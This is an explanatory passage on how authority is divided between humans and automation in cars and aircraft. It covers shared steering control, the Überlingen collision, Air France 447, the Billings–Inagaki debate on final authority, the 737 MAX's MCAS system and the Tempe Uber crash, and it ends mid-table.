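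The drivers then had to change lanes, sometimes with a vehicle in the blind spot. They crashed 50% less often if the first stage had lasted 15 seconds rather than 2. Who had started the transition made no significant difference to their driving at this point. Maggi and colleagues recommend gradual handovers. However, the 15-second trials included some in which the car had given up control at once, so the lower crash rate may come from the extra time with hands on the wheel.

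The driver-started takeovers were also somewhat artificial. Drivers took over because they had finished 280 arrow searches rather than because they had seen something worrying on the road. They had only a single screen in front of them and had to rely on the feel of the wheel to detect a vehicle in the blind spot, so real crash rates would be different.

### Sharing the wheel

With *haptic shared control*, the driver and a motor act on the steering wheel together, and each can feel or measure what the other is doing. In a simple version, the motor's torque is

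$$T = k(\theta_a - \theta)$$

where $\theta_a$ is the wheel angle that the automation has calculated, $\theta$ is the actual angle, and $k$ is the stiffness of the guidance. Suppose the automation's target is straight ahead, but the driver wants to hold the wheel at 10 degrees to pass a cyclist. At a stiffness of 0.1 newton metres per degree, the driver has to hold 1 newton metre, which is easy. At 1 newton metre per degree they have to hold 10, which takes real effort. Soft guidance is easy to correct but does little for an inattentive driver. Stiff guidance helps that driver more but is hard to overrule when it is wrong.

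de Winter and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper as a debate among its three authors. Abbink argues for haptic shared control. His main point is that drivers who feel the automation's steering all the time stay engaged and learn where it goes wrong, whereas supervisors get only occasional warnings. They can also correct it without switching it off. He accepts traded control once carmakers take responsibility for what the automation does, but as long as the driver is responsible, he thinks the driver should keep steering.

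His best evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while all those supervising the automation ran off it.

De Winter, who argues against shared control, replies that such failures are rare and that keeping the driver in the loop also leaves room for the driver's mistakes. He cites a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on emergency steering around a pedestrian. From its results, he calculates that if the automation steered correctly in 99% of emergencies and dangerously in the rest, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with automation alone, 55 with stiff shared control and 228 with soft shared control. The 99% is an assumption, and in emergencies a driver has little time to contribute anything useful.

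The two experiments don't contradict each other. Let $q$ be the share of critical situations that the automation gets wrong. Suppose that when it does, a crash follows with probability $r_t$ under traded control and $r_s$ under shared control. When the automation is right, suppose that traded control always avoids a crash but that under shared control the driver causes one with probability $e$. Shared control is then safer if

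$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{e}{r_t - r_s}$$

With made-up values of 80% for $r_t$, 30% for $r_s$ and 1% for $e$, shared control is safer if the automation gets more than about 2% of critical situations wrong. If $e$ is 5%, the threshold rises to about 9%. Flemisch's experiment suggests that $r_t$ can be much larger than $r_s$, and Bhardwaj's suggests that $e$ can be too large to ignore. Abbink and de Winter disagree mostly about $q$, which nobody has measured well for ordinary roads.

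### Conflicts and confusion at the wheel

Shared control has other drawbacks. If the automation starts to overtake while the driver wants to stay in the lane, they push against each other, a conflict called a control surplus. Software can try to predict the driver's intentions, but it will sometimes be wrong. De Winter and colleagues cite a survey in which people with commercially available systems trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable.

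Drivers may also be unsure who is steering. When the driver and the automation follow the same path, the guiding force is close to zero, so the wheel feels as it would with the system off. A driver who then relaxes their grip may be creating a control deficit. In Maggi and colleagues' experiment, drivers reported about the same amount of authority under all four designs, although the car's actual share varied widely.

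People also drive differently when they get help. In one simulator study, shared control reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but drivers drove at 113 km/h instead of 106. The higher speed gives the car about 15% more kinetic energy in a crash, which could easily outweigh the benefit of staying a centimetre closer to the lane centre. The researchers prevented the increase in speed by weakening the guidance above a certain speed.

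Petermeijer, who assesses both sides of the debate, adds that a driver with both hands on the wheel can still be thinking about something else, and that there is little evidence on whether shared control prevents this over long periods. He also describes one of the few direct comparisons of traded and shared control, in which the automation steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one on a test track. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off, whereas under shared control they had to push against the wheel but the guidance stayed on. They preferred shared control, at least in this situation.

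He proposes traded control where the automation can warn the driver early and bring the car to safety by itself, and shared control where the automation's limits are harder to predict. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a hypothesis. The proposal also leaves some transitions in place, because even shared control would have to switch off in the most complicated traffic.

### Does the design of a transition change the outcome?

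Who starts a transition clearly affects what people know and do around the time of the switch. Students made fewer mode errors and pilots understood the situation better when they made the switches themselves, and drivers resisted strong steering more when they had started the takeover. The evidence on safety is much more limited. In the lane-change test, drivers crashed less after a longer first stage, but who had started the takeover made no detectable difference.

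It's also unclear why starting a switch helps. People who start one themselves can pick a convenient moment, and they may switch less often or be able to change their minds. To separate these effects, researchers could pair participants, let one of each pair decide when to switch, and impose the same switches on the other at the same moments. If the first person still did better, the benefit couldn't come only from switching less often. The researchers could then give the second person a few seconds' notice, or a button to undo each switch, and see how much of the gap remained.

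## What authority is and how it becomes ambiguous

Any rule about who may start a transition is a rule about authority. Two pilots who know how to hand over control smoothly may still disagree about which of them should be flying. They may also agree on who should fly but not know whose orders to follow.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

People often lump four different things together as "being in charge":

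- *Ability* is having the means and skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, tools and helpers.
- *Authority* is permission to do something.
- *Control* is actually influencing the situation so that it develops as the controlling party wants.
- *Responsibility* is a duty to deal with something, and accountability afterwards for how it went.

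An operator who watches a tank overheat without touching the valve may have the ability and the authority to cool it, but is not controlling its temperature.

The two kinds of authority are *control authority*, which is permission to carry out a task, and *change authority*, which is permission to change who carries it out. In the experimental HAVEit cars, the automation could have permission to steer without permission to decide that it should. In ordinary driving, only the driver could change the mode, although the car could suggest a change. The designers gave the car change authority for a few situations, such as when a collision was too close for the driver to react or the driver ignored repeated alarms.

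A simple consistency rule connects these notions. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority to do, or have authority to do more than they are able to do. If each term stands for the set of tasks it covers, the rule is

$$\text{responsibility} \subseteq \text{authority} \subseteq \text{ability}$$

Suppose a controller runs the heated tank by itself and the valve has no manual setting, but the plant's managers blame the operator whenever the tank overheats. This breaks the rule, because the operator is responsible for a task they have no authority to do.

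The plant could give the operator authority by adding an override button. But if the tank can go from normal to dangerous in 5 seconds and the operator needs 30 to work out what is wrong, the operator still lacks the ability to act in time. Blaming the operator for an accident would seem fairer because of the button, even though the tank would be no safer.

The plant could satisfy the rule by giving the operator earlier warnings and more practice. Or it could limit the operator's responsibility to entering the right target and reporting alarms, and hold the people who built and maintain the controller responsible for the rest.

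When automation acts quickly, people are more likely to have the authority to control it without the ability to do so. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) cites the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, to which automated trading programs contributed. The programs traded faster than people could manage, so permission to stop one was of little use to anyone who couldn't act in time.

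Designers sometimes break the rule deliberately. When a HAVEit car braked in an emergency, the driver could still override it, even though the car had intervened because the driver was too slow to help. The designers accepted this because the law required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

### Degrees of authority

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines authority over a resource, such as an aircraft's controls, relative to another party that might use it. The weakest degree is *access*, the ability to use the resource when it is free. *Pre-emption* is the ability to take it from the other party. The strongest degree is a *control guarantee*, which means the other party can't take it back.

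| Party A has | Party B has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Each has to wait for the other to let go |
| Pre-emption | Access | A can take the controls from B, but B cannot take them from A |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Each can take the controls from the other indefinitely |
| Control guarantee | No access | A keeps the controls, even if A is not using them |

No row is best in every situation. If both parties have only access, they can't fight over the controls, but neither can rescue the other. If both can pre-empt, either can attempt a rescue, but the other can undo it.

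### Three kinds of ambiguity

Authority can be ambiguous in at least three ways.

- Nobody knows who holds control, which can lead to a control deficit, as perhaps in the Asiana pilots' delay in abandoning their landing.
- Two parties both act on the same controls, which creates a control surplus.
- Two sources give conflicting orders. It may be perfectly clear who is at the controls, but that person doesn't know whom to obey.

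A conflict over authority can also distract people from everything else. Tessier and Dehais report that in flight simulator experiments, people in conflict with an automated system devoted almost all their attention to resolving it and neglected visual and auditory alarms. They then understood the situation less well, which could lead to further conflicts.

### Überlingen: two sources of orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

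A controller in Zurich was directing both aircraft, which were flying at about 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. TCAS first warns pilots of traffic. If a collision still seems likely, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

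| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
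| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned the descent but had no official role on that flight and did not press the point.

The aircraft collided because the crews obeyed different sources of orders. Either source would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. If both crews had instead followed TCAS, taking 5 seconds to respond and then climbing or descending at the required 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have been about 1,500 feet apart after 36 seconds.

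The rules did not settle whether the Tupolev crew should obey TCAS or the controller. An international procedure told pilots to use TCAS but also left them free to exercise "their best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's operations manual described controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, but elsewhere it prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority.

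The rules also let responsibility pass from the controller without his knowledge. Once an aircraft departed from its clearance to follow a resolution advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from the aircraft that the manoeuvre affected, even if the crew had not reported it. He became responsible again only after acknowledging a report from the crew. The Boeing crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS ordered it, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the controller did not notice the message.

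Ambiguous authority was only part of the cause. The controller ordered the descent about a minute too late to keep the required separation. He was working alone at two workstations because his colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual collision alert on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. If the Zurich control center had had adequate staffing and working equipment, the crews might never have received conflicting orders.

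### How the rules changed

Two months after the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, sent its member states a letter citing its 1997 training guidance (ICAO, 2002). Under that guidance, pilots who received conflicting orders should follow TCAS. The guidance existed before the accident, but in a training document rather than as a clear operating rule.

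ICAO then approved new operating procedures for 2003. The amended text requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the same basic rule. ACAS is the general term for systems like TCAS.

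ICAO put TCAS ahead of the controller because a controller may contradict an advisory without knowing about it, and because TCAS coordinates its advisories with the other aircraft. Under the consistency rule, TCAS has greater authority because it is better able to resolve a conflict in the last half minute.

The clearer rule has not eliminated the problem. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* describes a crew who followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. They passed 0.6 nautical miles from another aircraft, with a height difference of only 50 feet. Both pilots were experienced managers at their company, whose procedures required them to follow TCAS, and investigators could not explain why they did not. One case doesn't show how often crews break the rule, but it shows that people may disobey a clear rule when someone urgently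 tells them to do something else.

Even with the new rule, controllers might still not know about an advisory. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically, so that they would not have to depend on a busy crew finding a free radio frequency to report them.

### Air France 447: two pilots on the controls

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The captain was resting when ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right seat said that he had the controls, and his colleague acknowledged this.

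The first transfer of control from the autopilot was clear. The copilot then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings could no longer produce enough lift. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The Airbus has two sidesticks that do not move together. If both pilots move their sticks, the computer adds their inputs, up to the maximum one stick can command. If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, the combined command is half nose-up. Neither pilot can feel why the aircraft isn't responding as they intended. A light and a recorded voice can warn them of a dual input, but these compete with other alarms in an emergency.

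Each stick also has a priority button that cuts out the other stick. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the left-seat pilot said he was taking control and took priority. The right-seat pilot took priority back almost immediately without saying so. Less than a minute before impact, both pilots moved their sticks at the same time, and the right-seat pilot told his colleague to take the controls.

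Both pilots had what Tessier and Dehais call pre-emption. Either pilot could take the controls by pressing the button, but the button did not determine who should have them.

This ambiguity probably made recovery harder. The left-seat pilot could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back, and his attempt to take over lasted only moments. But the ambiguity did not block the speed sensors, cause the first nose-up inputs or stop the crew from recognising the stall. The aircraft had already stalled when the pilots first competed for priority. By the time both moved their sticks near the end, they had very little height left to recover.

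A successful takeover might still not have saved the aircraft, because the left-seat pilot would have had to realise that it was stalled and push the nose down. The BEA attributes the accident mainly to the loss of speed information, the pilots' handling of the aircraft and their failure to recognise the stall, and does not list dual input as a main cause.

### Spoken exchanges and priority buttons

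In a common version of the spoken handover between pilots, the first pilot gives up control by saying, "You have the controls." The second pilot takes hold of them and says, "I have the controls." The first pilot repeats, "You have the controls," and only then lets go. The repetition confirms to the second pilot that the first heard the acceptance. A pilot who needs to take over urgently can start with "I have the controls," and the other should let go and confirm.

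The Boeing crew at Überlingen used a spoken handover well. Twelve seconds before the first TCAS warning, the copilot, who wanted to go to the lavatory, handed control to the captain, who confirmed it one second later. The copilot was still out of his seat when TCAS ordered a descent, but the captain knew he had control and switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the order.

The procedure takes almost no effort, but it depends on people speaking, listening and then doing what they said, which the pilots of Flight 447 did not always do. A priority button works even if the other pilot isn't listening, so the spoken exchange and the button compensate for each other's weaknesses. Mechanically linked sticks would let each pilot feel the other's inputs, but they could still push in opposite directions.

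Designers of robots face similar choices but have little guidance on them. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Only 13 mainly concerned the division of responsibility between people and robots. One of these requires a system to indicate whether the person or the machine should perform an operation at a given time. Another 11 concerned overriding the robot or shutting it down.

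### What if the party with authority is wrong?

A fixed rule of precedence can force people to follow a bad order. For example, TCAS might have incorrect altitude data, and it can't detect aircraft without transponders. A pilot with sole authority might faint. These risks seem to be a reason to let people use their judgement, as the rules did before Überlingen.

The trouble is that judgement is hard to coordinate. Suppose two crews each independently follow TCAS 90% of the time and the controller otherwise. They will follow different sources in 18% of encounters ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). If one in ten of these mismatches leads to disaster, that is 1.8% of all encounters. Now let $w$ be the share of encounters in which the TCAS orders would cause a disaster if both crews obeyed. Suppose that both crews following the controller is always safe. The fixed rule is then better if

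$$w < 0.81w + 0.018$$

This holds if $w$ is below about 9%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fixed rule can be worthwhile even if it is sometimes wrong. The calculation assumes that crews can't tell when TCAS is wrong. If they can, a narrow exception makes sense, such as the one for advisories that would endanger the aircraft. The ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction limits the harm from misusing this exception, because a crew that wrongly rejects "climb" still must not descend.

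An authority can also correct itself. The version of TCAS in both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its orders during an encounter, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft had already crossed in height and were more than 100 feet apart. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, so they never met these conditions. The designers had set the conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

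A rule of succession can set in advance who takes over from an incapacitated person, and when. Many airlines teach that if the pilot flying fails to respond properly to two challenges, the other pilot should assume incapacity and take control. This rule works better when a pilot has fainted than when a pilot gives confident but wrong answers. The Tupolev's copilot faced the second situation, and the colleague giving the wrong answers was more senior.

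Five experts whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed also questioned a fixed allocation of authority, pointing out that a robot might sometimes need to guide a person or temporarily overrule them, for example when time is short. But authority can shift without becoming ambiguous if everyone knows in advance what triggers the change and can tell when it has happened. The HAVEit cars met the first condition because they had change authority only in specified situations. At Überlingen, the controller's authority over the Boeing ended when TCAS ordered its crew to descend, but he had no way to see that this had happened.

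## Whether the human should always have the final say

Authority can be clearly assigned to a machine instead of a person. After the Überlingen collision, ICAO gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's, although a pilot still has to carry them out. A designer could go further and let a machine carry out its own decision or block the pilot's. The dispute over such designs is about *final authority*, the right to prevail when person and machine disagree.

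### Billings's case for keeping pilots in command

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, gave the classic argument that final authority should stay with people. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, relied on four premises:

- Pilots are responsible for the safety of a flight, and they cannot meet that responsibility without authority.
- Automation fails, and digital systems fail in ways that nobody predicts. Someone has to notice and carry on without them.
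- Flights run into situations that designers did not foresee, such as the engine failure that crippled a DC-10 near Sioux City in 1989.
- People cope with such situations better than computers do, because they can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw on similar experiences.

He concluded that the pilot must be in command and that designers should limit what automation can do alone. It should not be able to stall an aircraft or fly it into the ground without an explicit order, "and possibly not then". He described automation that oversteps as insubordinate. One example was an engine controller that cut an overspeeding engine to idle regardless of whether the other engines were running.

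The first premise is partly a choice about whom to hold responsible, since a manufacturer could answer for whatever its machine had authority to do. The second applies to people too. Billings accepted that pilots fail unpredictably, and he wanted automation to monitor them.

The last two premises are stronger, although the fourth is partly about the computers of 1991. They show that a flight needs someone who can improvise. But improvising takes time, so they don't show that a person should make every decision that must be made within two seconds. Billings conceded that automation must handle tasks too urgent for people to perform effectively.

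### Inagaki's reply

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, used that concession to argue against a fixed rule of human authority. He argued that such a rule fails when people have too little time, so final authority should move between person and machine as the situation changes. This is a form of adaptive automation.

Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft descend. When an alarm warned them of a mountain ahead, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust but did not retract the speed brakes. Inagaki thinks the aircraft could have avoided the mountain if the brakes had retracted automatically. Hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so automatic retraction would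 have helped the pilot do what he was already trying to do.

An autopilot can also carry out a command the pilot did not mean to give. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing. He then tried to lower the nose to land while the autopilot moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to raise the nose. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists these conflicting actions as a contributing factor.

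Inagaki suggests that people could approve certain life-saving actions in advance. The machine could then act in an emergency without further approval, and a person would still have made the basic decision. This narrows the disagreement with Billings, but advance approval covers only situations that someone has thought of.

### An engine failure on the runway

Inagaki's most precise argument concerns an engine failure during take-off. Each take-off has a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At or above V1, the pilot should continue, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway.

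Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, summarises his mathematical analysis of who should decide whether to abort a takeoff. An alert indicates that an engine has failed, but it may be false. The pilot can believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. The analysis counts three kinds of loss. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. It may stop unnecessarily, or it may brake too late and run off the end of the runway.

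| When the alert comes | Who can start to stop the aircraft by V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The machine, and the pilot even after some delay | The pilot |
| Nearer V1 | The machine, and the pilot if they don't hesitate | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1 | Only the machine | Depends on the circumstances |
| Too close to V1 for either to react | Neither | The machine |

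In the last row, continuing is the right choice whether or not the alert is true. A machine can continue every time, whereas a pilot who believes the alert might brake too late. In the first row, there is time to stop, and the pilot probably has the advantage because they may recognise a false alert and avoid an unnecessary stop.

The machine's advantage in the last row depends on the display. If the system shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting an engine failure, the expected losses become equal. Inagaki and colleagues also tested this in a flight simulator. Even with the clearer message, people with full authority sometimes braked too late, and some aircraft overran the runway. None did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off, but this result is less informative because continuing the take-off prevents late braking.

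The analysis leaves out aircraft that cannot fly. In 2017, the pilots of an MD-83 at Ypsilanti, Michigan, found after V1 that the nose would not rise, because high winds had damaged the elevator mechanism while the aircraft was parked. The captain abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the runway, but everyone survived. The NTSB endorsed his decision. A machine with authority only over engine failures would not have interfered, but one that blocked every stop after V1 could have killed everyone aboard. The accident supports Billings's third premise and is a reason to keep the machine's authority narrow.

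### A rule for when the machine should act

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a car that warns the driver of a hazard with one that brakes by itself. Both cars have to judge correctly that the situation is unsafe and that the driver isn't responding. When they do, a warning prevents an accident only if the driver acts on it, so automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents. But when there is no hazard, a warning is only annoying, whereas sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision.

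Adding costs to this comparison gives a simple rule. Let $p$ be the chance that the threat is real, given what the machine has detected, and $r$ the chance that the person acts in time. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, meaning a real threat that nobody deals with, and $F$ the cost of a false intervention. If the machine leaves the decision to the person, the expected loss is $p(1-r)M$. If it acts, and its action always works, the expected loss is $(1-p)F$. It should therefore act alone when

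$$p(1-r)M > (1-p)F$$

Suppose a miss costs 100 and a false intervention costs 5.

| | $p$ | $r$ | Loss if the machine holds back | Loss if it acts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence, little time | 0.9 | 0.3 | 63 | 0.5 | Act |
| Weak evidence, more time | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 4.75 | Hold back |

With these costs, if the person acts in time in 30% of cases, the machine should act when the threat is more than about 7% likely. The threshold rises to 20% if the person acts in time in 80% of cases, and to 83% if they do so in 99%.

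The rule tends to favour late action. As time runs out, the machine can gather more evidence and so avoid more false interventions, while the person becomes less likely to respond in time. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes a warning less useful. But a machine that acts by itself can wait as long as its own action will still work.

The rule leaves out several things:

- The machine's action may fail. If it works with probability $s$, the left side becomes $p(s-r)M$, so the machine should never take over from someone more likely to succeed.
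- The person and the machine may work against each other, as at Nagoya.
- One fault can affect several terms. A broken sensor can trigger a false intervention and also set off alarms that confuse the person.
- False interventions can repeat, and the second may do more harm than the first.
- People may come to depend on the machine, which lowers $r$. In one of Inagaki's experiments, 20 students used a cruise control that told them when to brake hard. After seven correct alerts, they were significantly slower to respond when an alert failed to appear.

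### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, has been in service since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot isn't avoiding it, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. The pilot can override it.

This design does well under the rule. The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene, so the threat is probably real. A pilot who still hasn't reacted may be unconscious or disoriented, so $r$ is low. A false intervention usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing.

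The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, have credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one 2016 case, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a dive at more than 600 knots. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover.

Some of the pilots counted as saved may have recovered on their own, but this is much less likely for those who were unconscious. A full assessment would also include the number of unnecessary pull-ups and any harm they caused.

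Auto-GCAS also leaves the flying to the pilot until an emergency. *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* proposes a similar arrangement for cockpits in general, where the automation monitors the pilot and intervenes when needed. This may avoid some of the out-of-the-loop problem, because the pilot is already flying.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

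Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted farther forward, changed how it handled close to a stall. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It measured this angle with only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

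On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's accident report, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely.

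On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut power to the motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel. They restored power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed it was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the aircraft properly.

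A high reading from a single sensor is weak evidence for a rare event. Suppose one flight in a million needs MCAS and one in 100,000 has a sensor that falsely reads high. A high reading then has only about a 9% chance of being correct. With $r$ at 0.3 and the other values used above, the expected loss is 6.4 from not acting and 4.5 from acting, so the rule narrowly favours acting. If a false intervention can destroy the aircraft, so that $F$ is also 100, the expected loss from acting rises to 91 and the rule favours not acting.

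Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation, which would have kept $F$ low. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Those alarms made it harder for pilots to work out what was wrong.

The pilots formally had the final say, because they could correct the stabiliser with switches or cut off its motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped other automatic movements of the stabiliser, did not stop MCAS. If the pilots used only the correction switches, MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds after they stopped. The right to override a machine is of little use if people don't know what they are overriding or have to keep doing it.

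The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. It addressed both the evidence MCAS needed and the harm it could do.

| | Auto-GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Predicted path hits mapped terrain | High reading from one sensor | High readings from two sensors that agree |
| Duration | Until the aircraft is clear | Repeated while the reading stayed high | One activation per event |
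| How pilots can prevail | Override it | Keep correcting the stabiliser, or cut off its motor | Pull back on the control column |

In the example above, two sensors that failed independently would both fail on only one flight in 10 billion, so a high reading from both would almost certainly be true. But sensors can share a cause of failure. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the working sensor because its reading differed from theirs, and later pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They regained normal control by switching off some of the units that supplied the false data.

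### Limits that pilots can push through

The A321's computers were enforcing a flight-envelope limit, which keeps an aircraft within a safe range of angles, speeds or forces. Pilots cannot exceed a *hard* limit by moving the controls, but they can exceed a *soft* one by pushing harder. Billings gives the Airbus A320 and the F-16 as examples of hard limits and the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 as an example of soft ones. Pilots can still get around the A320's limits by switching off parts of the system.

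Billings preferred soft limits, which pilots can override. He cited a crew who had to bank a large airliner at 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several crews who exceeded the permitted forces in an emergency. Nearly all of those aircraft survived, though with damage. He also argued that a hard limit puts the designer in command instead of the pilot.

Hard limits have an advantage in emergencies too. A pilot who knows that the aircraft won't stall can pull the stick fully back at once to avoid a mountain, without feeling for the limit. Pilots also exceed safe limits by mistake. On Air France Flight 447, the copilot stalled the aircraft after blocked speed sensors caused the computers to drop their protection against stalling.

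Suppose pilots reach a limit 10,000 times, and on 10 of those occasions they can avoid a crash only by exceeding it. A hard limit, which they cannot exceed, would cause 10 crashes. A soft limit, which they can override, would cause fewer crashes if pilots always exceeded it when they needed to and crashed by exceeding it wrongly fewer than 10 times. Nobody has good estimates of how often pilots need to exceed a limit or how often they would crash by exceeding one wrongly. Billings acknowledged that such emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence for either design.

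The same choice arises in cars. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up behind. The car could block the steering, or it could make the wheel stiffer but still let a determined driver turn it. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, this choice involves the same trade-off as choosing between stiff and soft steering guidance.

Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a car that blocked a lane change. They suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. False interventions can't explain the drivers' reluctance, because the computer in these experiments never made a mistake.

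## Clear authority with an unprepared supervisor

A person can know they have final authority and still be unprepared to use it. The 737 MAX pilots had an excuse, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Other supervisors have known what the automation was and that they were responsible for stepping in, but were looking elsewhere, or saw the danger coming and waited for the machine to deal with it. If such failures are common, making authority clearer on paper will prevent few accidents.

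### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo with an experimental system that did all the driving on mapped routes. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat.

The operator's duties were clear. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber required operators to monitor the road and the system, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Uber also banned phone use. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. She could take control at any time by steering, braking or accelerating.

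| Seconds before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
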